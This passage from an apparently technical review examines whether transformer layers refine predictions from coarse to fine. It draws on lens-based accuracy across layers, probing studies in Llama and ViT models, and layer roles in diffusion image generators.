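"Right" here means that the prediction matches the text that the model eventually generates, whether or not that text is correct. The difference between the two rates is then simply the gain in accuracy from one layer to the next, so over all layers

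$$\sum_l (\text{Fix}_l - \text{Break}_l) = \text{Acc}_{\text{last}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{first}}$$

Accuracy by this measure starts near zero and has to rise, because the last layer's predictions determine the text. Fixes must therefore outnumber breaks overall in any model of this kind. The informative findings are that the gains come late and with few breaks. The sample is only ten mathematics problems.

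Refinement describes predictions well on average, but breaks are not negligible in ordinary language models. In *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens predicts 47% of tokens correctly at some layer, but the final accuracy is 39%. The predictions for at least 8% of all tokens therefore go from right to wrong and stay wrong.

### Large steps before small ones

LLaDA's first layer changes the states much more than most later layers do. After that, states from adjacent layers are very similar, with an average cosine of 0.93 over all layers. But in Pythia-410M, the last layer turns the states about as far as the first, so the changes don't keep shrinking with depth in every model.

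The gains in accuracy don't shrink steadily either. In *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens gains 5.5 percentage points from layer 0, less than one point per layer on average from layers 1 to 4, and more than five points from each of layers 7 to 9. The last two layers add about two points each. If a "step" means progress towards the right word, some of the largest steps come well past the middle of the model.

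### From the current word to the next

Early states may describe the current word more than they predict the next one. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* counted how often the current word and the next word were among the logit lens's top five tokens in 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In Gemma-2-2B, the current word appeared more often until around layer 17 of 26, after which the next word did. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B also switched, but at different depths.

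In GPT-2, by contrast, nostalgebraist found that the lens almost never showed the current word, even right after the first layer. Each model uses a single matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding, so that can't explain the difference. The early readings clearly depend on the model as well as the lens, and "early layers guess common words" is only one possible description of them.

Edits to the states also point to a late switch. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as what month comes four months after May. They tried to change the answer from "September" to "October" in two ways:

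- They added the difference between the average states of "June" and "May" to the state of "May". This worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers.
- They changed the state of the last token by the difference between its averages before "October" and before "September". This worked mainly in the last third.

In about the same late layers, the angle between two tokens' states in ordinary text began to reflect how much their predictions differed. The straight-line distance between the states, which also depends on their lengths, had no stable relationship with that difference. Edits that changed only the direction of the last token's state still worked, while edits that changed only its length failed at every depth. This is partly because the final normalisation removes the length.

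These results divide the layers into a phase that processes the context and a phase that forms the prediction, but they don't show that either phase goes from general to specific. The late states encode which word comes next, and that word differs between positions, so this fits the account's idea of token-specific change in deep layers.

### Abstraction that rises and falls

Information about the text itself often appears in the opposite order, with single words before the relations between them. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) trained a simple classifier on each layer's states to detect properties of short texts. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, were easiest to detect in layers 2 to 7. Relations between two objects were easiest to detect in layers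 8 to 12, and analogies between four objects in layers 10 to 15.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 80 layers, didn't follow any steady order. Detection of relations and analogies peaked in layers 12 to 16, declined, and peaked again in layers 25 to 33. Bogdan suggests that the level of abstraction fluctuates with depth, or that several hierarchies run in parallel. The smaller model had no double peak in any experiment.

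Bogdan attributes the double peak to scale, but only the larger model is instruction-tuned, so this comparison can't separate the effect of scale from that of instruction tuning. A peak shows only where a property is easiest to read with a linear classifier. The model may compute the property earlier or use it later. Still, a second peak is hard to reconcile with one steady progression in either direction.

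Other proposals also have more than two stages. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) summarises one in which models join word pieces, build features, combine them into candidate predictions and then suppress irrelevant features. In another, models mix in context, compress it and then refine it for the task. The late stages of both resemble refinement, but neither proposal begins with a change shared by all tokens.

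### Layout and detail in images

With images, the order seems to depend on whether the model recognises or generates them. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) tested what a linear classifier or regression can predict from each layer of the image classifier ViT-B/16. Edges are local details, while a surface's distance from the camera depends on the layout of the whole scene.

| After layer | Edge detection (higher is better) | Average error in scene depth |
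|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.456 | 1.13 m |
| 3 | 0.817 | 1.08 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.88 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.88 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.99 m |

By layer 3, edge detection is almost at its best, while the depth error is still about the same as the best from a model with random weights (1.07 metres). Sanghavi places the best depth reading at layer 8, two to three layers after the peak for edges. The errors at layers 5 and 8 are the same at the reported precision, so the lag may be only a layer or two, but local detail still emerges before global layout in this model.

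Diffusion transformers, which generate images from random noise, supposedly do the reverse. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Perfect Depth with Semantics-Prompted Diffusion Transformers*, state that the early layers handle global structure and the later ones fine detail. They built this order into their model, which generates depth maps. Its first 12 layers work on patches 16 pixels wide, and its last 12 on patches 8 pixels wide, so the later layers have four times as many tokens. The model performs well, but because its design imposes the order, its performance doesn't show that an ordinary diffusion transformer would learn it.

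*FADE* (2025) has more direct evidence from a video generator. The early layers produce blurry outputs of mostly broad shapes, and the later layers add sharp detail. *DiP* (2025) argues that diffusion transformers as a whole learn layout well and detail poorly, and adds a separate component to supply the detail. Both claims can be true if the later layers of a plain diffusion transformer work on detail but do it badly.

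Evidence from other image generators may not apply to ordinary transformers. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) measured how each part of a U-Net, an older type of network, changes an image. In the half that builds the output, the contributions shift from broad shapes to fine detail. But this half works at low resolution first and higher resolution later, which largely forces that order. An ordinary transformer has the same number of tokens in every layer, so nothing comparable forces it to start with the layout.

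### Which senses the evidence supports

The contrast between recognising and generating images may also explain the mixed results for language, because a language model does something like both in a single stack of layers. It interprets the text, which seems to proceed from word pieces to words and then to relations, and it produces a next word, which seems to proceed from a set of candidates to a choice. The coarse-to-fine account could therefore be right about how predictions form but wrong about the early layers, where the coarse work is supposed to happen.

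For language models, the best-supported sense of "coarse to fine" is therefore that they narrow the candidates before making a final choice. In tuned-lens readings, common words come before words that fit the context, but this isn't evidence for a shared update. In several models, the last layers break the pattern of large steps before small ones. Image generators plausibly settle layout before detail, though the evidence is mostly observations rather than controlled tests, and the one image classifier tested here does the opposite.
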